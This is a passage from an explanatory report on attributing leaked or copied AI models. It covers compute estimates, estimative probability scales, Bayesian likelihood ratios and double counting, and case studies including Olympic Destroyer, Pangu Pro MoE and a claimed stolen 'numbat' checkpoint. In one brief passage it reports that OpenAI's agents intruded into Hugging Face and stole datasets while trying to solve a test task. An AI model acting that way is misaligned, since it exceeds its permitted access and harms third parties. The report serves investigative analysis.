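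Suppose a leaked mixture-of-experts model has 10 billion active weights. At Chinchilla's ratio, training would have taken 1.2 × 10²² operations, or a few days on 100 H100s. At the current median ratio, it would have taken 9.8 × 10²³, more than 80 times as many. An investigator who knows only the model's size can't tell whether a small start-up could have made it.

Published estimates often avoid this difficulty by using a disclosed number. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training models hosted on Hugging Face, takes its information from model cards, repository documentation and papers. An anonymous leak has no such documents, which would probably identify the developer anyway. Even a named developer may not disclose the token count. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) had to assume that Qwen3.5 was trained on the same 36 trillion tokens as Qwen3, and warns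 that the larger budgets implied by claims about the model family are unverified.

A model's performance indicates roughly how much training it had, but less reliably than it used to. Erben and colleagues point out that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power, and that the link between early training and capability has weakened. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from scores for them, adds computation that a count of pretraining tokens leaves out. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) puts this computation at 8 or 10 operations per weight for every token generated, depending on the method. A distilled model can also perform well partly because of another company's computing power.

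#### When the estimate narrows the field

To rule out a suspect, an investigator needs to know the least computing power that training the model could plausibly have taken and the most that the suspect could have obtained. For a very large model, the investigator can estimate the first figure without knowing how many tokens were used in training. If a model has a trillion active weights, even Chinchilla's low ratio of training tokens to weights gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take 20,000 H100s more than four and a half months. Few organisations could arrange that, and even fewer could do it unnoticed.

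The argument is much weaker for models trained with less compute. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI counted at least 201 models trained with more than 10²³ operations and another 126 that might have been, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. There are probably many more now. Some developers made several of these models, but the list of suspects would still be long.

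The total may also include another company's work, as with Composer 2. Llama 2, with 70 billion weights and about 2 trillion training tokens, took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations to train before Mistral began to retrain it as Miqu. No outsider knows how many operations the retraining added.

Confirming that a suspect used the necessary computing power takes operational evidence. A record that a company rented several million chip-hours in the months before a leak would be far more useful than a calculation that it could have afforded to. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud providers might be able to verify a customer's usage without seeing proprietary information, and discuss whistleblower protection as another check.

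### Data, staff and reason

The other strategic evidence is harder to measure. If a model knows a company's unpublished manuals, or is unusually good at a language with little text online, its developer may be someone who had access to the manuals or to more text in that language. A rare design may suggest a particular team. Both clues are weaker if more people had access to the material or the design, just as malware code is weaker evidence when several groups share it.

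A motive that many developers share does little to identify one of them. All three laboratories that Anthropic accused had a reason to want better coding models, but so did all their competitors. MiniMax's product plans were more useful evidence because they were specific to one company and had dates that Anthropic could compare with the traffic.

An investigator looking for an organisation that wanted to attack Hugging Face would have had little reason to suspect OpenAI, one of its customers. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the intrusion, and OpenAI describes the agents' actions as an unintended result of their attempts to solve the test. The stolen datasets made sense only as answers to the task the agents had been given.

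## How should confidence in a model attribution be stated?

An investigation into a leaked model might end with a near-perfect match between two sets of weights, a cloud provider's record that points to one company, and a reasonable guess about motive. The investigator then has to state a conclusion that somebody may act on. "Lab A made this model" would be too strong, and "the evidence is consistent with lab A" could express almost any level of confidence.

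Intelligence analysts have had the same trouble for decades. In the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent describes a case in which his office had to estimate whether the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. The Soviet leaders might not have decided yet, in which case nobody could have known the answer. Kent thought the analysts still had a duty to judge how likely an attack was and to find words that conveyed exactly that judgement to readers.

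### Words for probabilities

Most people prefer to express uncertainty in words, which feel more natural than numbers. Estimative language ties each of these words to a stated range of probability. US intelligence agencies take their terms from Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, which appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

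| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
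| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The two scales differ most in the middle. A US analyst who writes "roughly even chance" may mean slightly more than 50%, but a British "realistic possibility" is always less than that. Neighbouring US ranges also share an endpoint, so an analyst could call 80% either "likely" or "very likely". The British ranges have gaps, so an analyst who arrived at 52% or 77% would have to round.

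The UK government prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, and a reader who saw "55%" might think the estimate more precise than it was. This is a good reason to avoid a bare percentage for who trained a model, but a weaker one for lineage, where an analyst may have calculated a p-value from the weights. The US scale stops at 99%, so "almost certain" is its strongest term, even for a match as close as the one between Miqu and Llama 2. An investigator can report the p-value beside the term if they also explain what it measures.

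Fixed ranges help only readers who know them. In a survey published by the CIA, analysts and policy staff gave the probabilities they attached to common expressions. Both groups most often took "almost certainly" to mean 90%, although the range for "almost certain" now starts at about 95% in both the US and Britain. They most often put "unlikely" at 20%, which is the bottom of the US range and below the British one. For "highly likely", the most common answer was 90% among analysts but 80% among the policy staff who read their work.

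For both "highly likely" and "unlikely", about 80% of each group gave answers close to the most common one, so roughly one person in five understood the phrase noticeably differently. The survey wasn't an experiment, and people who put a number on an isolated phrase might read it differently in a report about a subject they know. Still, a writer can't assume that readers will use the official meaning. Printing the scale at the front of a report helps a little, and printing the range next to the word probably helps more.

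US agencies have tried using numbers to express uncertainty before. In January 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency began putting percentages into two of its main product lines, in what it called an experiment. The CIA attributes this partly to general dissatisfaction with the intelligence that the White House and other senior officials were receiving. When ODNI revised its directive nearly four decades later, it was still looking for better ways to express uncertainty, and it kept using words to express it.

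### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable a claim is, such as the claim that lab A trained a model, while confidence is how strong the basis for that judgement is. ODNI bases confidence on the logic and evidence behind the judgement, including the quantity and quality of source material, and on the analysts' understanding of the subject.

Suppose two investigators each think it about 70% likely that lab A trained a model. One has examined a hundred similar models, interviewed former employees and checked a cloud provider's records. The other has an anonymous tip from someone who has been right about 70% of the time. Both should write "likely", but the second investigator's estimate could fall to 5% or rise to 99% after one phone call, while the first's probably won't change much this month. A company deciding whether to sue now or wait for more evidence would want to know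 which kind of evidence the estimate was based on.

The UK government treats confidence partly as a guide to how easily a judgement might change. Its analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low after considering the information, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex or unstable the subject is. They also state what remains uncertain and, where possible, what would reduce the uncertainty. This statement is often more useful than the rating because someone can then look for the missing information.

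An investigator can have high confidence that something is unlikely. She might know a great deal about lab A, for example, and conclude that it probably did not train the model. If she writes "we have high confidence that lab A is unlikely to be the developer", a hurried reader may remember only "high confidence" and "lab A". To avoid such confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

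The rules on confidence came partly from the failure of the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. According to the National Intelligence University, that estimate was among those that used confidence language without explaining it. After the war, when searches had failed to find the weapons, Congress required reviewers to check whether analysts had properly expressed their uncertainty or confidence. The 2007 version of the directive then required analysts to state their level of confidence and explain the basis for it.

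Private companies don't have to state likelihood separately from confidence. When Anthropic attributed distillation campaigns to three laboratories "with high confidence", it gave no separate likelihood. Most readers will take the phrase to mean "almost certainly", and Anthropic may well have meant that, but intelligence agencies define the two terms differently.

### A disagreement about one judgement

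In January 2017, US intelligence agencies released a declassified assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. A short accompanying explanation of their methods, ODNI's *Background to “Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections”* (2017), says that an attribution is usually a series of judgements about whether an incident was isolated, who probably carried it out and why, and whether a foreign government ordered or led it.

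The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, wrote the assessment together. All three had high confidence that President Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to undermine faith in US democracy and harm Hillary Clinton's candidacy, and that the Russian government preferred Donald Trump. They also agreed that Putin had "aspired" to help Trump's chances when possible, though the NSA had only moderate confidence in this, while the CIA and the FBI had high confidence.

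The public version didn't explain the difference, but the CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) gives the NSA's reasons. The agency's analysts thought that the judgement had too few sources and no corroborating intelligence, and that the evidence allowed a different conclusion.

The CIA's reviewers agreed with the NSA, and thought that moderate confidence fitted the "aspired" judgement better than high confidence. The full assessment cited 173 intelligence reports and 74 open sources, but for this judgement it emphasised a single highly classified CIA report. By the assessment's own definitions, high confidence generally means high-quality information from multiple sources, while moderate confidence generally means credible and plausible information without enough corroboration.

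The report was credible, but one clause was ambiguous. A senior CIA officer remarked that "five people read it five ways". The reviewers checked the raw intelligence and found that the authors' interpretation fitted it best. Apart from the report, the authors had relied on the public behaviour of Russian officials and state media, and on the reasoning that harming Clinton amounted to helping Trump in a two-person race. The reviewers considered this reasoning sensible but noted that it was an inference. They also faulted the authors for leaving out some credible reports that Putin was more ambivalent about who won.

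The first draft put all three of Putin's supposed aims into one finding. Several good sources supported the first two, undermining faith in the election and denigrating Clinton, and everyone at the drafting meeting accepted high confidence in those. The third became a separate finding only after the NSA and a few others objected. Without that change, a weaker judgement would have been rated high confidence because of the strong evidence for the other two. Someone who writes "we attribute this model to lab A with high confidence" can make the same mistake if the evidence supports that rating only for the model's lineage.

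Even the published version gave only confidence levels for the "aspired" judgement and didn't state how likely the judgement was. Readers therefore can't tell whether the NSA thought it was just as probable as the CIA did but less well supported, or less probable too.

The review was itself political. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director under Trump, ordered it, and the CIA did not coordinate it with the other agencies. TRT World's *CIA challenges probe into Russia's support for Trump in 2016 election* noted that Trump had previously rejected the assessment, that the review had not overturned the judgement, and that a bipartisan Senate committee had reached the same conclusion in 2018. DiResta (2025), in *Retconning ‘Russiagate’*, accused Ratcliffe of encouraging people to rewrite history. But the criticism of the confidence level is sound regardless of who ordered the review, since the NSA had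 made much the same point before publication. The reviewers called the overall assessment defensible. Lower confidence in a claim means that it has less support than its authors thought, and readers who take it to mean that the claim is false are confusing the two scales.

### Why a p-value is not the probability of authorship

People easily mistake the p-value from a lineage test for the probability that the models are unrelated. The two figures can be far apart.

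The numbers in the rest of this section are assumed. An investigator compares a base model with 10,000 models on a sharing site, using a test that wrongly links one unrelated pair in a thousand. The test finds all five models that derive from the base, but it also flags about ten of the other 9,995 by chance. Only five of the about 15 matches are real, so each match is more likely to be false than true, even though every p-value is 0.001 or less.

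The investigator can fix that with a stricter threshold. At one in a billion, the expected number of false matches in the whole collection is about 0.00001, so practically every match is real. Tests on weights often give p-values far below one in a billion, so the distinction between the two probabilities rarely matters for lineage, though it matters a great deal for identifying who trained the final version.

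Suppose a test leaves no practical doubt that an anonymous model derives from lab A's open base model, which anyone could have downloaded. The investigator finds 100 other derivatives of that base that have known developers and are similar to the anonymous model in size, date and further training. Lab A trained 30 of them. Without other evidence, the probability that lab A trained the anonymous model is about 30%, or "unlikely" on both scales.

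Even a p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁰ would not change that 30%, because the match is equally probable whether lab A or someone else did the fine-tuning. The match therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 on the question of authorship.

Lab A can be the leading suspect and still be unlikely to be the developer. If the other 70 models come from 50 different developers, lab A is far more probable than any one of them. An investigator can reasonably start with lab A while thinking the developer will probably turn out to be someone else. A headline that named lab A as the "most likely" developer would be accurate, but it would lead nearly everyone to think that lab A probably built the model.

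#### Adding evidence from outside the weights

Now a cloud provider confirms that lab A finished a large fine-tuning job in the week before the file appeared. The investigator has to estimate how likely such a record would be if lab A trained the file, and how likely if somebody else did. If lab A trained it, the record would turn up perhaps 50% of the time, since the lab may also have chips of its own. If somebody else trained it, lab A would still have finished such a job that week perhaps 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 50% divided by 5%, which is 10.

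The effect is easiest to see by counting. Of the 30 models that lab A trained, 15 would come with such a record. Of the 70 that others trained, 3.5 would. The record therefore goes with lab A's models in 15 cases out of 18.5, or about 81%. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds that Lab A is the author start at 30 to 70. Multiplying them by 10 gives 300 to 70, which is a probability of 300/370, or about 81%. Lab A's authorship has gone from "unlikely" to "very likely".

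A small change in the estimates can change that conclusion. If lab A is busier and finishes such a job in 10% of weeks instead of 5%, the likelihood ratio is 5. The odds become 150 to 70, a probability of about 68%, which is only "likely". Few investigators outside the lab could tell whether 5% or 10% was right. The conclusion depends just as much on the starting figure, as the table shows using the US terms.

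| Share of comparable models that lab A trained | No other evidence | Likelihood ratio of 5 | Likelihood ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 10%, very unlikely | 36%, unlikely | 53%, roughly even chance |
| 30 of 100 | 30%, unlikely | 68%, likely | 81%, very likely |
| 60 of 100 | 60%, likely | 88%, very likely | 94%, very likely |

The share is open to argument because the investigator chooses which models to count. A hundred models whose developers signed their work may not resemble models that appear anonymously. If lab A puts its name on everything it means to release, an unsigned file could have less than a 30% chance of coming from lab A. But this reasoning doesn't apply to a leaked file, which would be unsigned whichever lab made it.

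Raising a starting probability of 30% to "almost certain" would take evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 44. One cloud record is unlikely to be that strong. An internal document that described the model and gave a hash of the file might be strong enough, if the investigator could show that the document existed before the leak.

Evidence against lab A goes into the same calculation. Suppose the lab's internal models usually carry a particular label in their settings file, and this one doesn't. If a missing label is half as probable for one of lab A's models as for anyone else's, its likelihood ratio is 1/2, which brings the 81% back down to 68%. An investigator who collects only the evidence for lab A will get too high a figure.

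### Counting one source twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if each new indicator adds information that the earlier ones didn't contain. Suppose a news site reports lab A's fine-tuning job a few days after the provider confirms it, and the investigator treats the article as a second indicator with its own ratio of 10. The combined ratio is then 100, the odds become 3,000 to 70, and the probability rises to 300/307, or about 98%, which makes lab A "almost certain" to be the developer.

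If the journalist's source was the same cloud provider, the article should not have changed the estimate. Once the provider had started telling people about the job, an article about it was equally probable whoever had trained the file, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the correct figure is still 81%. Counting weaker evidence twice causes a similar error. A likelihood ratio of 5 counted twice gives 75/82, or about 91%, instead of 68%.

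Sources often overlap only in part. The journalist may also have spoken to an engineer at lab A who knew about the job but had read the provider's statement first. The investigator should then estimate how much more probable the engineer's account is if lab A trained the file, given that the provider's record already exists. If it is twice as probable, the combined ratio is 20 and the probability is about 90%. Any number for such an overlap is mostly guesswork, but even a guess of 2 is better than multiplying by 10 again out of habit.

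In real cases, too, pieces of evidence may share a source. Ten more articles quoting Arthur Mensch's post would not strengthen Mistral's claim to Miqu, and several of Shields's malware matches could come from one code library.

The starting figure can also include evidence. If the investigator chose the 100 comparable models partly because they appeared soon after a large job at their developer's cloud provider, the 30% already reflects some of the evidence in the provider's record.

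Double counting also inflates the confidence level. Two indicators that seem independent look like corroboration, which could justify moving from low confidence to moderate. If they share a source and that source is wrong, neither counts as evidence, and the investigator who announced 98% is back at 30%. In its lessons from the 2016 assessment, the CIA advises reserving high confidence for judgements with multiple high-quality sources. That advice works only if analysts count original sources rather than the documents that repeat them.

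### A statement about an unidentified model

High confidence in lineage may be justified even when the evidence is a single statistical test, although the CIA's advice, taken literally, might seem to rule it out. Analysts want a second source mainly because the first may be lying or mistaken, and when the base model is open, anyone can repeat the comparison. The remaining risk is a mundane error, such as a mislabelled file or a software bug. A second analyst can catch most of these errors by downloading the models again and using a different method.

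A claim about authorship needs more explanation. ODNI tells analysts to separate information from assumptions, assess plausible alternatives, and explain how a judgement would change if an important assumption proved wrong. An investigator can do this in a few sentences for each judgement.

The statement below covers the invented file when the cloud record is the only outside evidence of who trained it. It uses the US terms and gives each likelihood and its confidence level in separate sentences. The judgement about the publisher also depends on the assumptions that lab A has always released models from its own account with a licence, and that this file came from a new account without a licence.

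> The file almost certainly derives from lab A's open base model. We have high confidence in this judgement because two analysts compared the weights separately, using different methods and fresh copies of both models, and anyone can repeat their work. Lab A very likely trained the final version (about 81%). We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on one cloud provider's record and on a sample of 100 signed models that may not resemble anonymous ones. We assumed that lab A finishes a large fine-tuning job in 5% of weeks. If the true figure is 10%, the probability falls to about 68%, and if the provider's record is wrong, it falls to about 30%. The main alternative is that another company fine-tuned the public base model. Lab A's training logs could settle the question. Lab A is unlikely to have uploaded the file itself (20–45%). We have low confidence in this judgement.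 The lab has always released models from its own account with a licence, but this file came from a new account and has no licence. We do not know who controls the account, but we have asked for the hosting site's login records, which might show this.

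## How do attributions go wrong, and which checks catch the errors?

An investigator who decides early that lab A developed the invented file might never consider that another company could have fine-tuned the public base model. He would then collect facts that fit lab A, many of which would fit the other company just as well.

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised a procedure called analysis of competing hypotheses to counter this habit, and described the procedure in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999).

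### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The analyst first lists every explanation worth considering, preferably with colleagues who disagree with her. She then lists the evidence, including anything she would expect to find but hasn't. She makes a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each item of evidence, and works along each row, asking how likely that item would be if each explanation were true. Without a method like this, people tend to look for support for the explanation they already favour.

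Some evidence is equally likely under every explanation, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 1. The analyst can ignore it, however impressive it seems. Heuer's example is a patient's high temperature, which shows that the patient is ill but does little to help a doctor identify the illness.

The analyst prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more in its favour. She also checks whether her conclusion would still hold if the few pieces of evidence it depends on were mistaken or planted, and notes what new evidence would change her mind.

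The procedure is popular, but there is little proof that it works. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) gave 50 intelligence analysts a test problem and randomly assigned some of them to use the procedure. Those analysts didn't follow all the steps, the evidence that it reduced their bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent. A table also doesn't prevent mistakes if it leaves out the right explanation or its entries are wrong. The most useful part is probably the question about each row, which an investigator can ask without drawing a table.

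### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disabled much of the organisers' network. The Wi-Fi failed, and the official website stopped working, so some visitors couldn't print their tickets. The malware, which the security firm Cisco Talos named Olympic Destroyer, spread between computers and wiped files.

Analysts soon found resemblances to several groups. Cisco Talos listed them in *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer?* (2018). One file name resembled those in the Lazarus Group's bank thefts, and the wiping method was also like that group's. Another firm, Intezer, had found code that Chinese groups used, and parts of the program worked like NotPetya, which Britain and the United States blamed on Russia that month. Cisco Talos declined to name anyone. The file names from the bank thefts had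 been public since 2016, so anybody could have imitated them.

Kaspersky then found what at first looked like much better evidence linking Olympic Destroyer to Lazarus, a North Korean group. Microsoft's programming tools add a small, undocumented record, known as the Rich header, to the programs they build. It lists the tools used and their versions. The header in Olympic Destroyer's wiper was identical to one in a Lazarus wiper and matched no other file Kaspersky had, malicious or harmless.

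In *The Devil's in the Rich Header* (2018), Igor Soumenkov of Kaspersky compared the header with the rest of the program. According to the header, the wiper was built with Visual C++ 6, which dates from 1998. But the program contained an error message about a Windows component that didn't exist in 1998, and its standard code came from Visual Studio 2010. Soumenkov concluded from this mismatch that somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus file as a false flag.

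| Evidence | If Lazarus did it | If someone framed Lazarus |
|---|---|---|
| File names and wiping method resemble those of Lazarus | Expected | Expected, since descriptions were public |
| The header is identical to one in a Lazarus wiper | Plausible, if Lazarus reused its tools | Expected |
| The header contradicts the code | Very hard to explain | Expected, if the copier was careless |

Only the last row separates the two explanations. Lazarus could in theory have forged its own header badly so that investigators would find the forgery and look elsewhere. But that would have been a strange risk, because leaving the header alone would have drawn less attention to North Korea.

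The forgery showed that someone wanted North Korea blamed, but not who. To identify the attackers, other researchers needed evidence that the attackers had not meant them to find. Andy Greenberg described one such search in *Wired* in 2019. Michael Matonis, then at FireEye, ignored the wiper and began with an infected Word document that hackers had sent to people connected with the Games. He found other documents made in the same way and traced the servers they contacted to a web domain that the FBI had listed in a warning about intrusions at US state election boards in 2016. In July 2018 US prosecutors charged officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over those intrusions.

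In October 2020 the United States charged six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455 over several attacks, including Olympic Destroyer. The British government also blamed the unit that day, and said it had tried to pose as North Korean and Chinese hackers.

A leaked model's settings file is about as easy to forge as a Rich header. Investigators can check the file against the weights, for example to see whether the model uses the tokens and layer sizes that the file describes. A mismatch would need explaining, though agreement wouldn't prove much.

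### Pangu Pro MoE

The next attribution went wrong without anyone planting false evidence. On 30 June 2025, the Chinese company Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. Within days, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed on the code-sharing site GitHub that Huawei had derived it from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open-weight model by Alibaba. The group said Huawei had expanded the smaller model and trained it further, a method called upcycling.

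HonestAGI compared Pangu and Qwen using their attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text. For each model, it calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each layer, a measure of how widely they are spread, and listed the results from the first layer to the last. The correlation between the two lists was 0.927, where 1 is a perfect match. HonestAGI called this an "extraordinary correlation", Reuters reported.

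Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim, saying that it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model and that its designers had made important innovations. It also said it had followed the licences of any open-source code it used. The licences mattered because people had found Alibaba copyright notices in Pangu's published code. But a developer can adapt the code that runs a model without taking the weights, so the notices are consistent with both the claim and the denial.

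Whether 0.927 is extraordinary depends on what unrelated models score. A critic on GitHub applied the same measure to Baichuan2-13B, a model by another Chinese company, and got these results:

| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 |
| Baichuan2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B | 0.87 |
| Baichuan2-13B and Qwen2.5-14B | 0.86 |
| Baichuan2-13B and Pangu Pro MoE | 0.84 |

Nobody had accused Baichuan of copying either company. The suspected pair still scores highest, but the gap is small. Ranking first among four pairs gives a p-value of 1/4 if the other three are a fair sample of unrelated models. They are not really a full sample, because all three include Baichuan.

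Two unrelated models can score high if the standard deviation of their weights changes from layer to layer in a similar way. Suppose the standard deviations in five successive layers are 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.0 in one model, and 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.5 and 1.7 in another. No two numbers in the same position agree, but both sequences rise and their correlation is 0.98. Developers who choose similar designs and training methods may well get sequences with similar shapes. The measure also discards the most useful evidence, which is the order of the weights. Reordering a set of weights doesn't change its standard deviation, but the exact tests of lineage depend on that order.

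The critic's figures show that a score of 0.92 is weak evidence either way about whether Huawei built Pangu from Qwen. An anonymous author who claimed to have worked on Pangu later alleged that colleagues had retrained other companies' models and presented them as their own. The allegation could be strong evidence if it contained checkable details, but a reader who knows neither the author nor the project can't tell whether the author made it up out of a grudge. Both models' weights are public, so anyone can run a better test by comparing individual units. If Huawei had made Pangu's experts from Qwen's hidden layers, many of the experts' units should still correspond to particular units in Qwen.

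HonestAGI could easily have avoided its mistake. Before accusing anyone, an investigator can run the measure on a few dozen pairs of models with known, separate origins, including some with the same general design as the suspect. Nikolić and colleagues' trouble with badly chosen controls was another form of the same problem.

### numbat

Around the beginning of November 2026, a Hugging Face account called burner22 uploaded what it described as a stolen Anthropic model. According to the description in burner22's *numbat*, it is a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) from the company's next Mythos-class model, with about 14 trillion parameters in 114 layers. The files total 7.72 terabytes. On 1 November, it was still unclear whether any of these claims were true.

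The file could be what burner22 claims, or it could be random numbers arranged to look like a model. Somebody could also have built it from weights that anyone can download, perhaps by copying and altering the experts of an open-weight model. burner22 gives four reasons to believe the claim.

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published part of the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. As burner22 points out, a comment in that code reads "Remove this section when we launch numbat." But anyone with a copy of the leaked code, which ran to around 500,000 lines (Fortune, 2026), could find the codename. The leak did not include any model weights, so it can't explain where burner22 got them. A codename that nobody outside Anthropic knew would have been better evidence, provided the company later confirmed it.

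The name may even count slightly against the upload. The programmer who wrote that comment in or before March seems to have expected a launch, but burner22's checkpoint was still in its first phase of training, at step 1,830,000 of about 1.96 million. This doesn't prove much, because developers write such notes long in advance and launches slip.

burner22 says the architecture matches what one would expect of such a model. It mixes two kinds of attention, Gated DeltaNet and multi-head latent attention, and each layer sends every token to 48 of 1,224 experts plus one shared expert. Researchers outside Anthropic have published both kinds of attention, and a fabricator would probably choose a design that people found plausible. Anthropic hasn't published its own designs, so outsiders can compare this one only with their guesses.

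It is a little odd that the weights are in NVFP4, a number format from the chip company NVIDIA, when burner22 says Anthropic made this copy to run evaluations on Trainium2, an Amazon chip. NVIDIA lists only its own Blackwell chips as supported hardware for its NVFP4 versions of two open-weight models. But Anthropic's staff could still store the weights in NVFP4 to save memory and convert them to another format before calculating with them.

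**Internal consistency.** According to the model page *GLM 5.2 NVFP4*, NVFP4 stores each weight as one of a few 4-bit values and gives every block of 16 weights a shared 8-bit scale. If the scale is 1/64, a weight of 0.045 becomes 2.88, which is rounded to 3, the nearest available value. A program that reads the weight back gets 3/64, or about 0.047. burner22 says that every scale in the file works, the rounding is within bounds, and the values survive conversion and reconversion exactly.

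Random numbers would also pass if the fabricator ran them through ordinary conversion software. One public example is cyijun2k's *deepseek-v4-tiny-random-nvfp4*, a file of random weights for testing whether software loads the format properly. According to its page, the text it generates is meaningless. Nobody can check the rounding from numbat alone, because the check requires the original weights, which burner22 says never left Anthropic's computers.

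**Matching file sizes.** burner22 says that the sizes, the number of tensors (arrays of weights) and the index agree across 772 files, but a short program can make them agree. The file format requires each file's length to equal the length declared in its header, according to *leviathan-19t*, the page of a model that deliberately contains nothing.

An earlier empty model shows that a model's large size is weak evidence that it is real. A user called tsfrm filled *vacuum-16t* with zeros and declared 16.5 trillion parameters. Hugging Face counted it as 8.25 terabytes, but tsfrm sent only about 692 kilobytes, because every block of data was the same and the site needed only one copy. Random numbers don't repeat like this, so a fabricator who used them for numbat would have had to send all 7.72 terabytes. One determined person could do that in about 17 hours at a gigabit per second.

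So a careful fabricator could have supplied all four. They are evidence that burner22 made some effort, as either a thief or a hoaxer might.

#### The missing seven trillion parameters

The sceptics' objection is no better. They pointed out that burner22 claims about 14 trillion parameters while the model's Hugging Face page shows 6.8 trillion, which looks like a hoaxer's mistake.

The way the files store weights probably explains this. Hugging Face takes its parameter count from the file headers, according to *vacuum-16t*. A reply in the forum thread *Parameter Count & Shape Discrepancies in 4-bit vs. Higher bit LLM models* explains that in many 4-bit files one byte holds two weights. A header that lists bytes therefore gives roughly half the real count.

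Genuine models have the same discrepancy between stated and displayed parameter counts. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters according to NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2-NVFP4* (2026). Hugging Face displays 381 billion for another NVFP4 copy, harmya-modal's *GLM-5.2 NVFP4*, which stores its weights in the same three data types as numbat. The page for NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-NVFP4* (2026) gives 284 billion in its description, but Hugging Face displays 167 billion.

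The file size offers a second check. Each weight takes 4 bits and shares an 8-bit scale with 15 others, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight, so 7.72 terabytes would hold about 13.7 trillion weights. A real model would keep some weights at higher precision. If 50 billion of them took 16 bits each, the total would be about 13.6 trillion, and the headers would list about 6.8 trillion items, not counting the scales. (Hugging Face seems to leave the scales out for harmya-modal's model too, since including them would have raised its count from 381 billion to well over 400 billion.) All of burner22's figures are consistent if "~14T" is a rounded 13.6 trillion.

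This removes the objection without helping burner22. A fake in NVFP4 would have the same display, the same size and the same apparent shortfall.

#### Tests that would decide

The most useful check would be to run the model on ordinary text and measure how well it predicts each token. Its vocabulary has 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, so assigning every token equal probability gives a loss of 17 bits per token. A model with random weights would do no better. A large model near the end of its first phase of training should have a loss of only a few bits per token.

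burner22 says that holding the weights would take about 85 Trainium2 chips, but a single test passage doesn't need them all in memory at once. A patient investigator could load one of the 114 layers at a time, about 68 gigabytes on average, and pass the intermediate results to the next. Reading the whole model from a disk at 3 gigabytes a second would take about 43 minutes. It would be wise to do this on an isolated machine or to rewrite the loading program, since the one in the repository is burner22's own code.

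The upload also includes a file of evaluation results. If the model runs, the investigator can repeat any evaluations that use public tests and compare the scores. This would expose a hoaxer who uploaded random weights with invented good scores, because the model couldn't achieve them.

If the model predicts text well, the next step is to test its lineage against the large open-weight models. A match would strongly suggest that somebody built it from public weights. Without a match, somebody must have paid to train it from scratch. If the model uses 49 of its 1,225 experts for each token, about 4% of its weights, or 540 billion, would be active at a time. Even at Chinchilla's low ratio of training tokens to weights, training it would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or some 20 million hours on H100 chips, which few companies could afford and a hoaxer wouldn't pay for.

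| Test | Random numbers | Built from open weights | Anthropic's checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of ordinary text | 17 bits per token or worse | Probably good, unless the changes damaged it | Good |
| Repeating the recorded evaluations | Scores don't match | Scores match only if the fabricator really ran them | Scores match |
| Lineage against open-weight models | No match | Match | No match, unless Anthropic started from public weights |
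| Comparison with Anthropic's own copy | No match | No match | Nearly exact match |

The first three tests could expose a hoax, but even if numbat passed them all, they wouldn't show that it came from Anthropic rather than another company that can train a model this large. The tokenizer, the file that defines how the model divides text into tokens, might help. Anthropic's service reports how many tokens a text uses, so anyone can compare its counts with numbat's. If the counts matched on thousands of unusual texts, the tokenizer would very probably be Anthropic's. A mismatch would be weaker evidence against Anthropic, because a new model may have a new tokenizer.

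Anthropic could settle whether numbat is its model by comparing one block of the file with its own checkpoint from the same step, allowing for the rounding. A bare denial would be weaker evidence, since a company whose most valuable model had been stolen might prefer people to think the file was a fake. Until somebody runs one of these tests, the best guide is how often an anonymous account turns out to have a real stolen frontier model. Miqu shows that such a file can be genuine, but it came from a customer who already had a copy, and it was small enough for ordinary users to try within days. The numbat file is unlikely to be Anthropic's, but confidence in that judgement should be low because it depends almost entirely on a guess about how rare such thefts are.

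## Who should publish an attribution, when, and with what evidence?

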